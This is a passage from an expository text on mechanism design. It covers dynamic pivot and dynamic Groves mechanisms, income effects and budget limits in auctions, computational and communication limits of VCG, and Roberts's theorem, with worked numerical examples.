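Suppose values are private again, but the group makes a decision in every period and participants keep learning. A firm that leases a radio licence for a year, for example, finds out how much it can earn from the licence. The efficient decision must then account for what people may learn and what today's choice makes possible later.

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the pivotal mechanism to settings where participants' private information changes over time. Participants report their current information in each period. Decisions may affect how that information develops, but nobody can learn about one participant's information from another's. Everyone values a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now, with δ below 1.

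Let a* be today's efficient decision and b the decision that would be best for everyone except i. Let W_−i(a) be the greatest total value that the others could expect from the next period onwards if today's decision is a. Participant i's transfer today is

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} [v_j(a*) − v_j(b)] + δ[W_−i(a*) − W_−i(b)]

The sum is what the others lose today because of i, and the remaining part is what they lose in the future. The transfer is never positive, because b is the best choice for the others.

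A queue shows how a payment combines the others' loss today with their gain later. Three people each have one job for a machine that does one job per period, and the jobs are worth 100, 80 and 50. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the most valuable job should go first. The others lose 80 today, because the second person would otherwise have used the machine. But from the next period their remaining jobs are worth 80 + 0.9 × 50 = 125 instead of 50, a gain worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 today. The first person therefore pays 80 − 67.5 = 12.5, which is what the others lose by waiting one period. The second person pays 5 when their turn comes, and the last pays nothing.

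With learning, the price can exceed what any rival currently expects to earn. Suppose that firm 1 knows that a licence is worth 95 a year to it. Firm 2's value is equally likely to be 0 or 100, and firm 2 will know which after using the licence for a year. Firm 3's value is 40. Without firm 1, the best plan would be to let firm 2 try the licence and pass it to firm 3 if firm 2's value turned out to be 0. The expected total is

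50 + 0.9 × (½ × 1,000 + ½ × 400) = 680

where 1,000 and 400 are the totals from earning 100 or 40 every year. This is equivalent to 68 a year, so firm 1 pays 68 a year, although neither rival expects to earn more than 50 in the first year.

The licence should not always go to the firm with the highest current value, either. If firm 1's value were 90, giving it the licence for ever would bring 900. Letting firm 2 try the licence for a year, then giving it to firm 1 if firm 2's value turned out to be 0, would bring 50 + 0.9 × (½ × 1,000 + ½ × 900) = 905.

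### Why truth is no longer dominant

When a mechanism runs repeatedly, the others can react to i's earlier reports, which they cannot do if it runs only once. Suppose that firm 1 values a licence at 95 and its only rival values it at 80, so firm 1 normally pays 80 and gains 15 a year. Suppose also that the rival will report zero in every later year if firm 1 reports zero this year. Firm 1 should then lie and report zero, because it would give up 15 this year but gain an extra 80 in each later year. Yoon adds that today's report also affects everyone's future information, because it affects today's decision.

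Reporting truthfully is still best for agent i if the others are honest from now on, whatever their current information is. Bergemann and Välimäki prove this by working backwards. If i will receive its marginal contribution from the next period onwards, then i's payoff from any report today is the total value that the report leads to, minus what the others could have achieved without i. An honest report leads to the highest total value.

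This standard is called periodic ex post truthfulness, because it covers what people know so far but not what they will learn later. A firm that pays for a licence and later finds it worthless will wish it had reported something else. But at every point, participants want to report honestly and stay in the mechanism.

According to Yoon, the dynamic pivot mechanism belongs to a wider class of dynamic Groves mechanisms. In each, the discounted sum of i's transfers equals the others' total value plus a term that i's information does not affect. The designer can also move payments between periods, for example by taking a deposit at the start and returning it later with interest. Bergemann and Välimäki rule this out by requiring that people neither pay nor receive anything once they can no longer affect any decision. With this requirement, and if participants' possible valuations are varied enough,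 the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient one that is periodic ex post truthful and that everyone is always willing to stay in.

### Balancing the budget over time

The dynamic pivot mechanism takes money out of the group. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) balances the budget by adapting the expected externality mechanism, so honesty is best only on average. The adaptation is difficult because participants learn one another's earlier reports and can use their own reports to change what others later pay them.

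Suppose a seller reports a cost this year, and a buyer learns next year whether a good is worth 4 or 10, with equal chances. If the seller's cost is 6, the buyer should buy only if the good is worth 10. Charging the buyer 6 in that case gives the buyer a reason to report the value honestly. But if the seller receives the money, the seller has a reason to exaggerate the cost, because the average payment is 3 after a report of 6 and 4 after a report of 8.

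The solution is to have the buyer pay only the charge minus its average. After a reported cost of 6, the buyer pays 3 if the value is 10 and receives 3 if it is 4. The buyer still pays 6 more after reporting 10 than after reporting 4, so honesty remains best. After a reported cost of 8, the buyer pays 4 or receives 4. These payments average zero whatever cost the seller reports, so the seller can't gain from them by lying. The buyer also pays the seller a separate amount, equal to what the buyer can expect to gain from the good given the seller's report, which makes the seller honest about the cost.

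In general, each participant is paid in each period the change that their report causes in the value the others can expect, and the others fund this payment. Participants might still want to leave after bad news. Athey and Segal found conditions under which they stay. These require participants to be patient and their information to keep changing so that today's bad luck eventually stops mattering.

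## What if willingness to pay depends on wealth or a budget?

Every mechanism so far has relied on quasilinear utility, under which a decision is worth the same to a person regardless of how much money they have. This assumption is doubtful when the sums are large. *A general characterization of the minimum price Walrasian rule with reserve prices* (Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa, 2025) uses as a motivating example the sale of five British mobile phone licences in 2000 for £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of the country's GDP. *Vickrey Allocation Rule with Income Effect* (Saitoh and Serizawa, 2008) points out that a company that pays too much for a licence may be less able to operate, which changes the benefit it gets from the licence.

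An income effect is a change in willingness to pay that comes from having more or less money. It is positive if people would pay more when they have more money left. This can happen when each further loan costs a firm more than the last. *Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa, 2025) gives an example of a negative income effect in low-frequency radio licences, which need fewer base stations and so appeal more to operators that are short of cash.

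### Why the Groves argument fails

If a transfer changes a participant's valuation, the proof that truthful reporting is best no longer works, and the designer has no fixed valuation to include in the total.

Suppose neighbour A wants the path for cycling but doesn't yet own a bicycle. The path is worth +50 to A if A's charge is at most 20, because A can then still afford a bicycle, and only +10 if the charge is higher. B and C together lose 30, so A's pivotal charge is 30 if the path is built. Neither decision is efficient given the charge that comes with it. If the neighbours don't build, A pays nothing, so the path would be worth 50 to A and the total of +20 favours building. If they do build, A pays 30 and can't buy the bicycle, so the path is worth only 10 to A and the total is −20.

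Paying A 15 in every case would solve this problem, since A's net payment for the path would fall to 15. But A might have a different limit. Green and Laffont prove that no choice of transfers works for every possible limit, in an appendix to the 1977 paper that contains their uniqueness theorem. They consider a participant who values a project more once the transfer they receive passes a threshold x. A mechanism is successful if the project goes ahead exactly when the valuations, measured at the transfers people receive, add up to at least zero. If such participants are possible, no mechanism is both truthful and successful.

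1. Fix the others' reports and let their total for the project be R, a negative number. A might also be quasilinear, so by the uniqueness theorem A's transfer is h without the project and h + R with it, where h doesn't depend on A's report.
2. These transfers must stay the same when A is not quasilinear, because a truthful mechanism can have only one transfer for each decision.
3. Now let A's threshold x lie between h + R and h, and let the project be worth more than −R to A above the threshold and less than −R below it.
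4. Without the project, A's transfer is above x, so the total is positive and the project should go ahead. With it, A's transfer is below x, so the total is negative and the project should not.

The problem is partly the test for efficiency. A would pay at most 20 for the path, and B and C would need 30 to accept it, so building it could not make all three better off, whatever they paid each other. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other decision and transfers would make someone better off without making someone else worse off or costing the designer money. Leaving the path unbuilt meets this standard. Under quasilinear utility, the Pareto efficient decisions are exactly those with the greatest total value. Shinozaki and colleagues show that a similar test still works for auctions with income effects if we measure each person's valuations from the position in which the mechanism leaves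 them.

The efficient decision then depends on the transfers. If A had first received a gift of 15, A would pay up to 35 for the path, and building it would be efficient. So a designer can no longer choose the decision first and then look for transfers to support it.

### One item for each buyer

Truthful reporting is still optimal in a second-price auction for one item when there are income effects. Each bidder reports their willingness to pay, the most they would give for the item if they had paid nothing so far. Suppose again that these amounts are 100, 70 and 40 for the painting. The first bidder faces a price of 70, which their own report cannot change, and wants to buy at any price below 100, so their willingness to pay at other levels of wealth doesn't matter.

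The result is also Pareto efficient. The winner would rather pay 70 for the painting than keep the money and go without it, so they would not resell it for less than 70. The second bidder still offers at most 70 because they have spent nothing, so the two have no reason to trade.

The same reasoning covers several identical items when each buyer wants only one. With m items, the m highest bidders win, and each pays the (m + 1)th highest bid. Saitoh and Serizawa prove that this is the only rule that is truthful, Pareto efficient and voluntary, and that never pays buyers. According to *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Kurashita and Sakai, 2026), Toyotaka Sakai characterised the rule in the same year as Saitoh and Serizawa, and showed that efficiency can be replaced by the condition that nobody prefers another person's outcome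 to their own.

When the items differ, one number per buyer is not enough. Suppose three buyers each want one house and would pay at most these amounts, in thousands.

| | House X | House Y |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 100 | 80 |
| Buyer 2 | 80 | 70 |
| Buyer 3 | 50 | 40 |

Buyers 1 and 3 are quasilinear. Buyer 2 would pay only 10 more for X than for Y at these high prices. But if Y cost 40, buyer 2 would have more money left and would pay up to 30 more for X.

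The pivotal mechanism, applied to the table, gives X to buyer 1 for 50 and Y to buyer 2 for 40. This is inefficient, because buyer 2 would now pay 30 to swap houses and buyer 1 would accept anything above 20. The mechanism also rewards lying. Buyer 2 would rather have X for 60 than Y for 40, and can get X at that price by claiming that it is worth 100.

The solution is to use competitive prices, at which every buyer gets the house they like best, or no house if they prefer that, and any unsold house has a price of zero. The lowest such prices here are 60 for X and 40 for Y. Buyer 2 takes X. Buyer 1 is indifferent between X and Y and takes Y, and buyer 3 would gain nothing by buying either. If X cost less than 60 while Y cost 40, buyers 1 and 2 would both want X.

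Gabrielle Demange and David Gale proved in 1985 that such markets always have a lowest set of competitive prices, with or without income effects, and that charging these prices makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. The prices must be the lowest for this to hold. Any price from 70 to 100 is competitive for the painting, but at 100 the winner would pay their own bid and could do better by lowering it.

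Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, prove that when there are more buyers than items, this is the only rule that is truthful, Pareto efficient and voluntary, and that never pays buyers. Wakabayashi and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of buyers and to sellers who also value the items. Each item's reserve price must then equal its value to the seller.

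Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, replace efficiency with two weaker conditions: every item is sold, and buyers with identical preferences end up equally well off. If buyers may have any income effects, the lowest competitive prices are again the only solution. If all buyers are quasilinear, other rules also meet the conditions, because there are fewer possible misreports that a rule must deter.

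### Several items for each buyer

When buyers may want more than one unit, the price a buyer pays for the first unit can change how much they would pay for the second, which gives a rival a reason to lie.

Suppose two buyers compete for two identical units. Buyer 1 values the first unit highly, and would pay up to 70 for the second if the first costs 30, but only up to 60 if the first costs 50. Buyer 2 has quasilinear preferences and values a first unit at 66 and a second at 30.

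In Vickrey's rule, buyer 1 pays what each unit would have been worth to buyer 2. So buyer 1 can have one unit for 30 and the other for a further 66. Buyer 1 takes both because 70 is more than 66.

If buyer 2's values were 62 and 50 instead, buyer 1 would pay 50 for the first unit and would then refuse to pay 62 for the second. Buyer 2 would get it, at a price of at most 62 if participation is voluntary. A buyer 2 whose true values are 66 and 30 would therefore gain at least 4 by reporting 62 and 50. Buyer 2 has no chance of winning a second unit, but exaggerating its value makes buyer 1 pay more for one unit and leaves buyer 1 with less to spend on the other, so buyer 2 wins it.

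Changing buyer 1's prices doesn't help. Buyer 1 might have been quasilinear, and if losers pay nothing, Vickrey's prices are the only truthful and efficient ones for quasilinear buyers. As in Green and Laffont's proof, the same prices must then apply when buyer 1 has income effects.

Shinozaki and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. When buyers are quasilinear and value each unit slightly less than the one before, with differences as small as we like, Vickrey's rule is truthful, efficient and voluntary, and never pays losers. If buyers may also have just one further preference, with decreasing values and a positive or negative income effect, no rule has all four properties.

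The theorem doesn't cover buyers who value each unit at least as much as the one before. One such buyer typically takes everything, so the sale resembles an auction of a single item, and a rule with the four properties exists. According to Shinozaki and colleagues, *Efficient Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods* (Baisa, 2020) also found truthful and efficient auctions for two buyers or two units when a single number describes each buyer's preferences. In the example above, buyer 2 reports two numbers and misreports the second to change the result for the first. Baisa also notes that people often cite departures from quasilinearity to explain why sellers don't use Vickrey's rule for several units.

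The same difficulty arises when the items differ. Kazumura and Serizawa (2015), in *Efficiency and strategy-proofness in object assignment problems with multi demand preferences*, showed that if buyers may have any preference for just one item, also allowing a single preference for several items makes the four properties incompatible.

A designer can respond by restricting what buyers may receive. Shinozaki and Serizawa (2025), in *Constrained efficiency and strategy-proofness in package assignment problems with money*, require only that no permitted allocation be better for everyone. One rule that works sorts the items into fixed bundles, limits each buyer to one bundle, and charges the lowest competitive prices for the bundles. But a buyer who would gain most from two bundles cannot have both.

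### Fixed budgets

A budget is an extreme income effect. A bidder with a value of 150 per unit and a budget of 100 behaves like a quasilinear bidder up to a total payment of 100 but cannot pay more.

A budget causes little trouble when there is a single item, since a bidder's willingness to pay is the lower of their value and their budget. Suppose one bidder has a value of 100 and a budget of 60, and another has a value of 80 and a budget of 70. The second wins and pays 60. The first values the item more but can't offer enough to buy it back.

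*Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) studies the sale of several identical units through the "clinching auction", which Lawrence Ausubel designed for bidders without budgets. The price per unit rises from zero, and bidders demand as many units as they can afford until the price reaches their value. Whenever a bidder's rivals together demand fewer units than remain, that bidder immediately gets ("clinches") the difference at the current price. Each payment reduces the bidder's remaining budget and therefore their later demand.

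Suppose there are two units. Bidder 1 has a value of 150 per unit and a budget of 100, and bidder 2 has a value of 200 and a budget of 140.

1. Below a price of 50, both bidders can afford two units, so nobody clinches anything.
2. At 50, bidder 1 reaches the last price at which two units are affordable. That leaves one unit for bidder 2, who clinches it for 50 and has 90 left.
3. Both bidders compete for the other unit until the price reaches 90, where bidder 2 runs out of money. Bidder 1 gets the unit for 90.

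The total value is 350, although bidder 2 values both units at 400. The outcome is still Pareto efficient because bidder 2 has only 90 left and bidder 1 would not sell for less than 150.

If the auctioneer knows the budgets, bidders can misreport only their values, and a bidder's reported value determines when they quit. Reporting the true value is a dominant strategy because a bidder who quits too early misses units priced below their value, and one who quits too late pays more than units are worth. Dobzinski and colleagues also prove that with two bidders and almost any known budgets, no other deterministic auction is truthful, Pareto efficient and voluntary while also never paying out more money than it collects.

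If the budgets are private, bidder 1 can gain by claiming to have 110. Bidder 2 then pays 55 for the first unit and has 85 left, so bidder 1 gets the second for 85 instead of 90. As before, bidder 1 raises the price of the rival's first unit so that the rival has less to spend on the next.

No other auction can avoid the problem. An auction that is truthful when budgets are private is also truthful when they are known, so with two bidders it would have to produce the same results as the clinching auction, where a bidder can gain from this lie. An auction for more bidders would have to work when all but two have no money and no interest in the items, so it is impossible too. *A note on the impossibility of multi-unit auctions with budget-constrained bidders* (Yi, 2023) proves the impossibility for bidders who value each additional unit less than the last. It also reports a result by Fiat and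 colleagues that efficiency can be impossible with different items, even when everyone knows the budgets.

An auctioneer who insists on truthful bidding can accept some inefficiency instead. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, in *Multi-unit Auctions with Budget-constrained Bidders*, design a truthful auction that sometimes leaves units unsold but raises close to the maximum revenue when no bidder's budget is large compared with that revenue.

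The impossibility also depends on the ban on paying bidders. The simplest Groves mechanism avoids the budget problem by paying losers the others' total value, so nobody needs to spend anything, but this is very expensive for the auctioneer. According to Dobzinski and colleagues, Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided the impossibility in another way for a good that the auctioneer can divide into any shares. In that case a bidder can gain only by overstating its budget, and they use this to design a truthful and efficient auction with random payments.

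An even simpler method works for divisible goods if everyone's value is high enough. Each bidder pays their whole budget and gets a share of the good in proportion to it. With budgets of 100 and 140, bidder 1 would get 5/12 of the good and bidder 2 would get 7/12. Neither could pay an overstated budget, and neither would gain by understating theirs if each valued the whole good at 576 or more.

If all budgets are zero, money plays no part, and any allocation that hands out every unit is Pareto efficient when people differ only in how much they value a unit. The auctioneer can then ignore the reports. This no longer works when preferences are richer. *A Gibbad-Satterthwaite Theorem for Public Good Economies* (Moreno and Moscoso, 2001) considers a government that divides a fixed budget among three or more public goods, without transfers between citizens. If citizens may have any continuous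 preferences that favour more of each good and mixtures over extremes, a truthful and Pareto efficient rule always picks one particular citizen's favourite division of the budget.

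## What if the best outcome is too hard to compute?

The proof that reporting truthfully is best assumes that the designer finds d* exactly. That is easy when three neighbours choose between two kinds of path and no path. But if 5 bidders compete for 30 different items, the designer must find the best of about 10^21 ways to hand out the items.

Bidders also have a lot to report. An item's value may depend on what else the bidder gets. A left shoe is worth more with the right one, and a second ticket to the same concert may be worth less than the first. Each bidder therefore has to report a value for every bundle, and m items make 2^m − 1 bundles. With 30 items, that is more than a billion numbers per bidder.

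### Why the best division is hard to find

Suppose each bidder wants only one particular bundle, so every report is short. The designer still has to find the set of non-overlapping bundles with the greatest total value, which is NP-hard. A method that always solved this problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the number of items and bidders would give equally fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve that quickly. Nisan and Ronen (2011) note in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that with m items, even guaranteeing much more than 1/√m of the best total is NP-hard. With n bidders, the pivotal mechanism has to solve the problem n + 1 times, once with everyone and once with each bidder left out.

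Even with unlimited computing power, communication would still be a problem. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that, in general, bidders cannot avoid reporting a billion numbers by answering only the questions that matter, even if everybody is honest. The argument for two bidders works as follows.

1. Take any valuation v for bidder 1, and suppose that bidder 2 values each bundle S at v(all items) − v(all items except S). Every division of the items then has the same total, v(all items). For example, if v is 3 for item A, 4 for item B and 10 for both, bidder 2 values A at 6, B at 7 and both at 10, and every division is worth 10.
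2. Suppose that another valuation w, matched with its own partner in the same way, leads to exactly the same conversation. What bidders say depends only on their own valuation and on what they have heard, so the conversation would also be the same if v met w's partner or w met v's partner. All these cases end in the same division, in which bidder 1 gets some bundle S.
3. S is a best bundle for bidder 1 when v meets w's partner, so v(S) − w(S) is at least v(T) − w(T) for every bundle T. When w meets v's partner, the same inequality holds in reverse. The difference between v and w is therefore the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so v and w are identical.

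Each possible valuation requires a different conversation, so the bidders must exchange at least as much information as it takes to describe one valuation in full.

Accepting an approximate outcome helps only a little. With two bidders, the designer can sell all the items as one bundle to the higher bidder. Each bidder then reports only one number, and the result always achieves at least half of the best total value. Guaranteeing any more than half requires communicating at least 155 million bits for 30 items, and that minimum grows exponentially with the number of items.

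The problem is much easier if items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. Nisan and Segal show that the designer can then quickly find a price for each item at which the bidders' own choices produce the best division. But this condition is restrictive, and if valuations are only submodular, a slightly weaker condition meaning that an item adds no more value to a large bundle than to a smaller one within it, finding the exact optimum again takes exponential communication.

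### Why a nearly best decision breaks truthfulness

A designer might keep the Groves transfers but choose the decision with a fast method that gets close to the best total. Suppose a participant values decision a at 5 and decision b at 8, while the others together value them at 6 and 4. The totals are 11 for a and 12 for b. To save time, the designer goes through the decisions in order and takes the first whose total is within 10% of the best. The designer therefore chooses a, since 11 is more than 90% of 12.

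Under the simplest Groves mechanism, the participant gets 5 + 6 = 11 by reporting honestly. If it reports 20 for b instead, b's reported total rises to 24, and a is no longer within 10% of the highest total. The designer then chooses b, and the participant gets 8 + 4 = 12.

This lie raises the true total. Nisan and Ronen point out that with Groves transfers, a participant's only possible reason to lie is to help the method reach a better decision. But participants have to guess when help is needed. If the others valued b at −3 instead of 4, the totals would be 11 and 5, and the same lie would make the designer choose b, cutting the participant's payoff from 11 to 5. A smaller lie, reporting 10 for b, would give the best result in both cases. However, the 10% margin grows with the totals. If the others valued a at 60 and b at 58, b would still have the higher total, but a report of 10 would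 be too low to make the designer switch from a. The participant has no dominant strategy, because the best report depends on the others' values. When several people try to correct the method at once, each guessing what the others will report, the result can be far worse than the approximation itself.

### Maximising exactly over fewer decisions

The designer can shorten the list of possible decisions before anyone reports, until it is feasible to find the best one on it. The original proof still applies, because it works for any set of possible decisions. For example, an auctioneer with n bidders might consider only the n decisions that give everything to one bidder. This is a second-price auction for the whole lot, and it achieves at least 1/n of the best possible total value.

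Nisan and Ronen prove that, in auctions of several items, Groves transfers make truthful reporting a dominant strategy only if the decision method, apart from ties, maximises exactly over a fixed list of divisions. If the list is incomplete, a bidder can miss out on an item that nobody else wants. Suppose that one bidder wants only the painting and another wants only the piano. An auctioneer who sells everything as one lot gives both to the same person, who has no use for one of them. The same problem arises with any incomplete list. Take a division that is missing from the list and suppose that each bidder wants exactly the bundle it would give them. The designer must choose another division, so somebody misses an item that nobody else wants.

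When the designer is minimising costs, the loss can be unlimited. Suppose that a message must cross a network of privately owned links, and the list leaves out one route. If the links on that route are cheap and all other links become ever more expensive, the designer still has to pay for another route.

Qiu and Weinberg (2024), in *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees*, work out how good such a list can be. Their mechanism fixes many ways to divide the items into k chunks, and a bidder can receive any combination of chunks from one of these divisions. If k is about the logarithm of m, the number of combinations stays manageable. For any k items, some division puts them all in different chunks, so the designer can allocate the k most valuable items as well as possible. This guarantees a share of the best total value proportional to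 (log m)/m, and no short list can do better by more than a constant factor. With submodular valuations, a similar design guarantees a share proportional to √((log m)/m). So far, no deterministic truthful mechanism with manageable communication has guaranteed more than the best list known at the time.

Nisan and Ronen also suggest keeping the imperfect method and removing the reason to lie. Participants report their valuations and may add an appeal, which is a different set of reports for the method to try. The designer runs the method on the original reports and on every appeal, then picks the result with the greatest total according to the original reports. The participant in the example could report 5 and 8 honestly and appeal with a value of 20 for b. The designer would then find b and choose it, because 12 is more than 11. If the others valued b at −3, the appeal would do no harm. This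 doesn't make truth a dominant strategy in the full sense, but people who know of a useful lie do better to put it in an appeal than in their report.

### A greedy auction for single bundles

An auctioneer who gives up Groves transfers can use other methods to choose the outcome. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, studies single-minded bidders, each of whom wants one particular bundle. The auctioneer ranks the bids by value divided by the square root of the bundle's size, then goes down the list and accepts every bid whose items are all still available.

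The square root is a compromise between ranking bids by value alone and ranking them by value per item. Suppose there are 100 items. If the auctioneer ranked bids by value alone, a bid of 1.01 for everything would beat 100 bids of 1 for one item each. If the auctioneer ranked them by value per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item would beat a bid of 100 for everything. In both cases, about 99% of the value is lost. With the square root, the loss is never more than 90%. In general, with m items, the method achieves at least 1/√m of the best total, which is about as good as any fast method can guarantee.

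Groves transfers don't ensure truthful reporting here either. Suppose X wants item A, Y would pay 13 for A and B together, and Z would pay 5 for B. Y's rank is 13/√2 ≈ 9.19 and Z's is 5. If X reports 10, X and Z win. Without X, Y would win, so the pivotal formula charges X 13 − 5 = 8. If X values A at 8.5, X loses to Y by reporting honestly but gains 0.5 by reporting 10 and winning A for 8.

Lehmann and colleagues' alternative charges a winner the lowest bid that would still have won. For X this is 9.19, so X no longer wants to win if its value is 8.5. Z pays nothing, because any bid for B wins once X has taken A. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy because a higher bid can only move a bidder up the list. Each bidder therefore faces a single threshold for winning, which their own report cannot change.

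The restriction to single-minded bidders is necessary. Suppose a bidder with no rivals values A at 10 and the pair at 13. The bid on A ranks higher, at 10 against 9.19, so the auctioneer would give the bidder only A. By bidding only on the pair, the bidder would get both items.

### Lotteries

Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, first suppose that bidders can receive fractions of bundles. The designer can then find the exact optimum by linear programming, and Groves transfers make truthful reporting each bidder's best strategy. The remaining task is to turn the fractions into whole bundles.

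Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B together at 12, bidder 2 values B and C together at 10, and bidder 3 values A and C together at 10. Only one of them can win, so the best total is 12. If bidders can win fractions of their bundles, each can get half, for a total of 16. The pivotal payments are then 0 for bidder 1 and 1 each for bidders 2 and 3.

For these bundles, allowing fractions never raises the best total by more than a factor of 1.5. The designer divides the fractions and the payments by 1.5, which scales every payoff equally, so truthful reporting is still best. Each bidder now has one third of a bundle, and the designer holds a lottery that gives each a one-third chance of winning the whole bundle. Bidders 2 and 3 pay 2 if they win, so their average payment is 2/3, which equals the scaled payment. The expected total is 16/1.5 = 10.67.

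In general, Lavi and Swamy show how to find a suitable lottery whenever a fast algorithm can be used to prove that allowing fractions raises the best total by at most some factor. For auctions of m different items this factor is about √m, so their mechanism guarantees the same share of the best total as the greedy method, but for any valuations that bidders can describe briefly.

Truthful reporting is a bidder's best choice only on average over the lottery's outcomes, so the mechanism suits bidders who don't mind risk. Dividing by the factor also loses value in easy cases. If there are 100 items and one bidder values the whole lot far more than anyone else does, that bidder still gets only about a 10% chance of winning it.

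A stronger form of random mechanism, called universally truthful, picks at random among mechanisms in which truth is a dominant strategy, so even a bidder who knows the random choice in advance has no reason to lie. Posted prices work this way. Bidders arrive one at a time, and each buys their favourite bundle from what remains, at prices they cannot influence.

### Which decision rules can be truthful?

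A different question is whether any transfers at all could rescue a given decision rule. Fix the others' reports, and suppose that participant i gets decision a by reporting v and decision b by reporting w. In a truthful mechanism the transfer can depend on i's report only through the decision, so

- v(a) + t(a) ≥ v(b) + t(b)
- w(b) + t(b) ≥ w(a) + t(a)

Adding these gives

w(b) − w(a) ≥ v(b) − v(a)

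This condition is called weak monotonicity. If a change of report moves the decision from a to b, the change must not lower the reported value of b relative to a. In a single-item auction, this means a winner who raises their bid still wins.

The 10% rule fails this test. When a participant values a at 5 and b at 8, they prefer b by 3, and the designer picks a. If the values are instead 0 and 2.9, the totals are 6 and 6.9, so a is no longer within 10% and the designer picks b, even though the participant's preference for b is weaker. For honest reporting to be best in both cases, the compensation for accepting a would have to be at least 3 and at most 2.9, so no transfers can make this rule truthful.

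Weak monotonicity compares two reports at a time. Adding the inequalities around a loop of three reports, which lead to a, b and c, gives a similar condition, and so does adding them around a longer loop. If the condition holds for every loop, the designer can find suitable transfers with the same kind of shortest-path calculation that sets prices on domains with gaps. On a convex domain with finitely many decisions, checking pairs of reports is enough.

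These conditions allow surprisingly few rules when people can have any valuations. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if at least three decisions can result, every truthful rule picks the decision that maximises

c(d) + w_1·v_1(d) + ... + w_n·v_n(d)

Here the weights w_i are fixed numbers that are not negative and not all zero, and c(d) is a fixed bonus for each decision. Computer scientists call such a rule an affine maximiser. The transfers are Groves transfers adjusted for the weights, so a participant with a positive weight receives

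t_i = (1/w_i)·[c(d) + Σ_{j≠i} w_j·r_j(d)] + h_i(r_−i)

Suppose the neighbours give B a weight of 3 when they choose between paved, gravel and no path. Gravel is worth 45 to A, −20 to B and 5 to C, so its weighted total is 45 − 60 + 5 = −10, and they build nothing. Because of B's report, the others lose the 50 that gravel would bring them, and B pays only a third of this, 16.7.

Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, dictatorship is the only possibility without money. Roberts's theorem shows that money widens the possibilities only to weighted sums, which include dictatorship as the case where one person has all the weight. It also explains why shortening the list of decisions is a natural repair, since leaving out a decision is the same as giving it an enormous negative bonus.

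The theorem doesn't cover decisions between two options, where majority voting is truthful. It also doesn't cover auctions in which bidders care only about their own items, which rules out some valuations. The greedy auction and posted prices are truthful in such auctions without maximising any weighted sum.

### Goals other than the total

A designer may want to give more weight to people who would otherwise do badly. Laffont and Maskin (1979) show in *On the Difficulty of Attaining Distributional Goals with Imperfect Information about Consumers* that private information rules out most such goals. Their model has a public good of variable size and valuations of the thermostat kind, θK − K²/2, plus a constant. No truthful mechanism maximises social welfare if it is a strictly concave function of the valuations, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to somebody with less.

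Weak monotonicity shows why. Suppose A's values with and without the path are either 9 and 0 or 111 and 100. A designer who favours the worse off might build the path only in the first case, although A's preference for it is stronger in the second. A would then have an incentive to misreport in one of the two cases whatever the transfers, because A's choices depend only on the differences, 9 and 11.

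Laffont and Maskin then look at weights based on ability to pay. Suppose a unit of money is worth λ_i to person i, and only i knows λ_i. If the designer maximises a weighted sum of the benefits, truthful mechanisms exist only when the weights are proportional to 1/λ_i. Money matters less to rich people, so their benefits must get more weight. A poor person with λ = 2 and a rich one with λ = 0.5 may both get a benefit of 10 from a park, but they would pay 5 and 20 for it, and the designer can learn only these amounts from payments. Weights based on facts that don't affect preferences also fail, since anybody could claim them. But if the designer can observe people's wealth, they can redistribute money separately from the decision.

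When the set of possible valuations is smaller, some mechanisms outside the Groves family are also truthful. Suppose that two housemates with ideal temperatures θ_1 and θ_2 share a thermostat, and the designer weights each one's valuation by the other's ideal. The best setting is then 2θ_1θ_2/(θ_1 + θ_2), which for ideals of 18 and 24 is about 20.6 degrees, compared with 21 when the valuations are weighted equally. Because this setting rises with each ideal, there are transfers that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, but they are not Groves transfers.

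Finishing a job quickly is another goal that a sum of working times does not capture. Suppose that ten machines have different owners, and that each of ten tasks takes the first machine 0.99 hours and any other machine 1 hour. The Groves mechanism minimises total working time, so it gives every task to the first machine, which finishes after 9.9 hours. Giving each machine one task would finish the job in an hour. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that, with n machines, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than n times the optimum, and Novikov dates the proof to 2023. With two machines, randomness lowers this factor from 2 to 7/4 for a universally truthful mechanism, according to *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026).

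### How much does truthfulness cost?

The greedy auction and the lottery match the best guarantees of fast algorithms that don't need to ensure truthful reporting, so for such bidders requiring truthfulness does little harm in the worst case. But general valuations are so hard that even those algorithms do badly. In easier problems, requiring truthfulness does weaken what a fast algorithm can guarantee.

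In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou, Michael Schapira and Yaron Singer gave the first example of a large gap between what ordinary algorithms and truthful mechanisms can guarantee. A group chooses k of m possible projects, and everybody benefits from all of those chosen. If valuations are submodular, repeatedly adding the project that increases the total value most achieves at least 63% of the best total. But no deterministic truthful mechanism that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total.

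*VC v. VCG* (2009) applies the same kind of argument to auctions. If a short list of decisions guaranteed a good share of the best total, it would have to contain every possible division of some fairly large subset of the items. Finding the best decision on the list would then mean solving the original hard problem for that subset.

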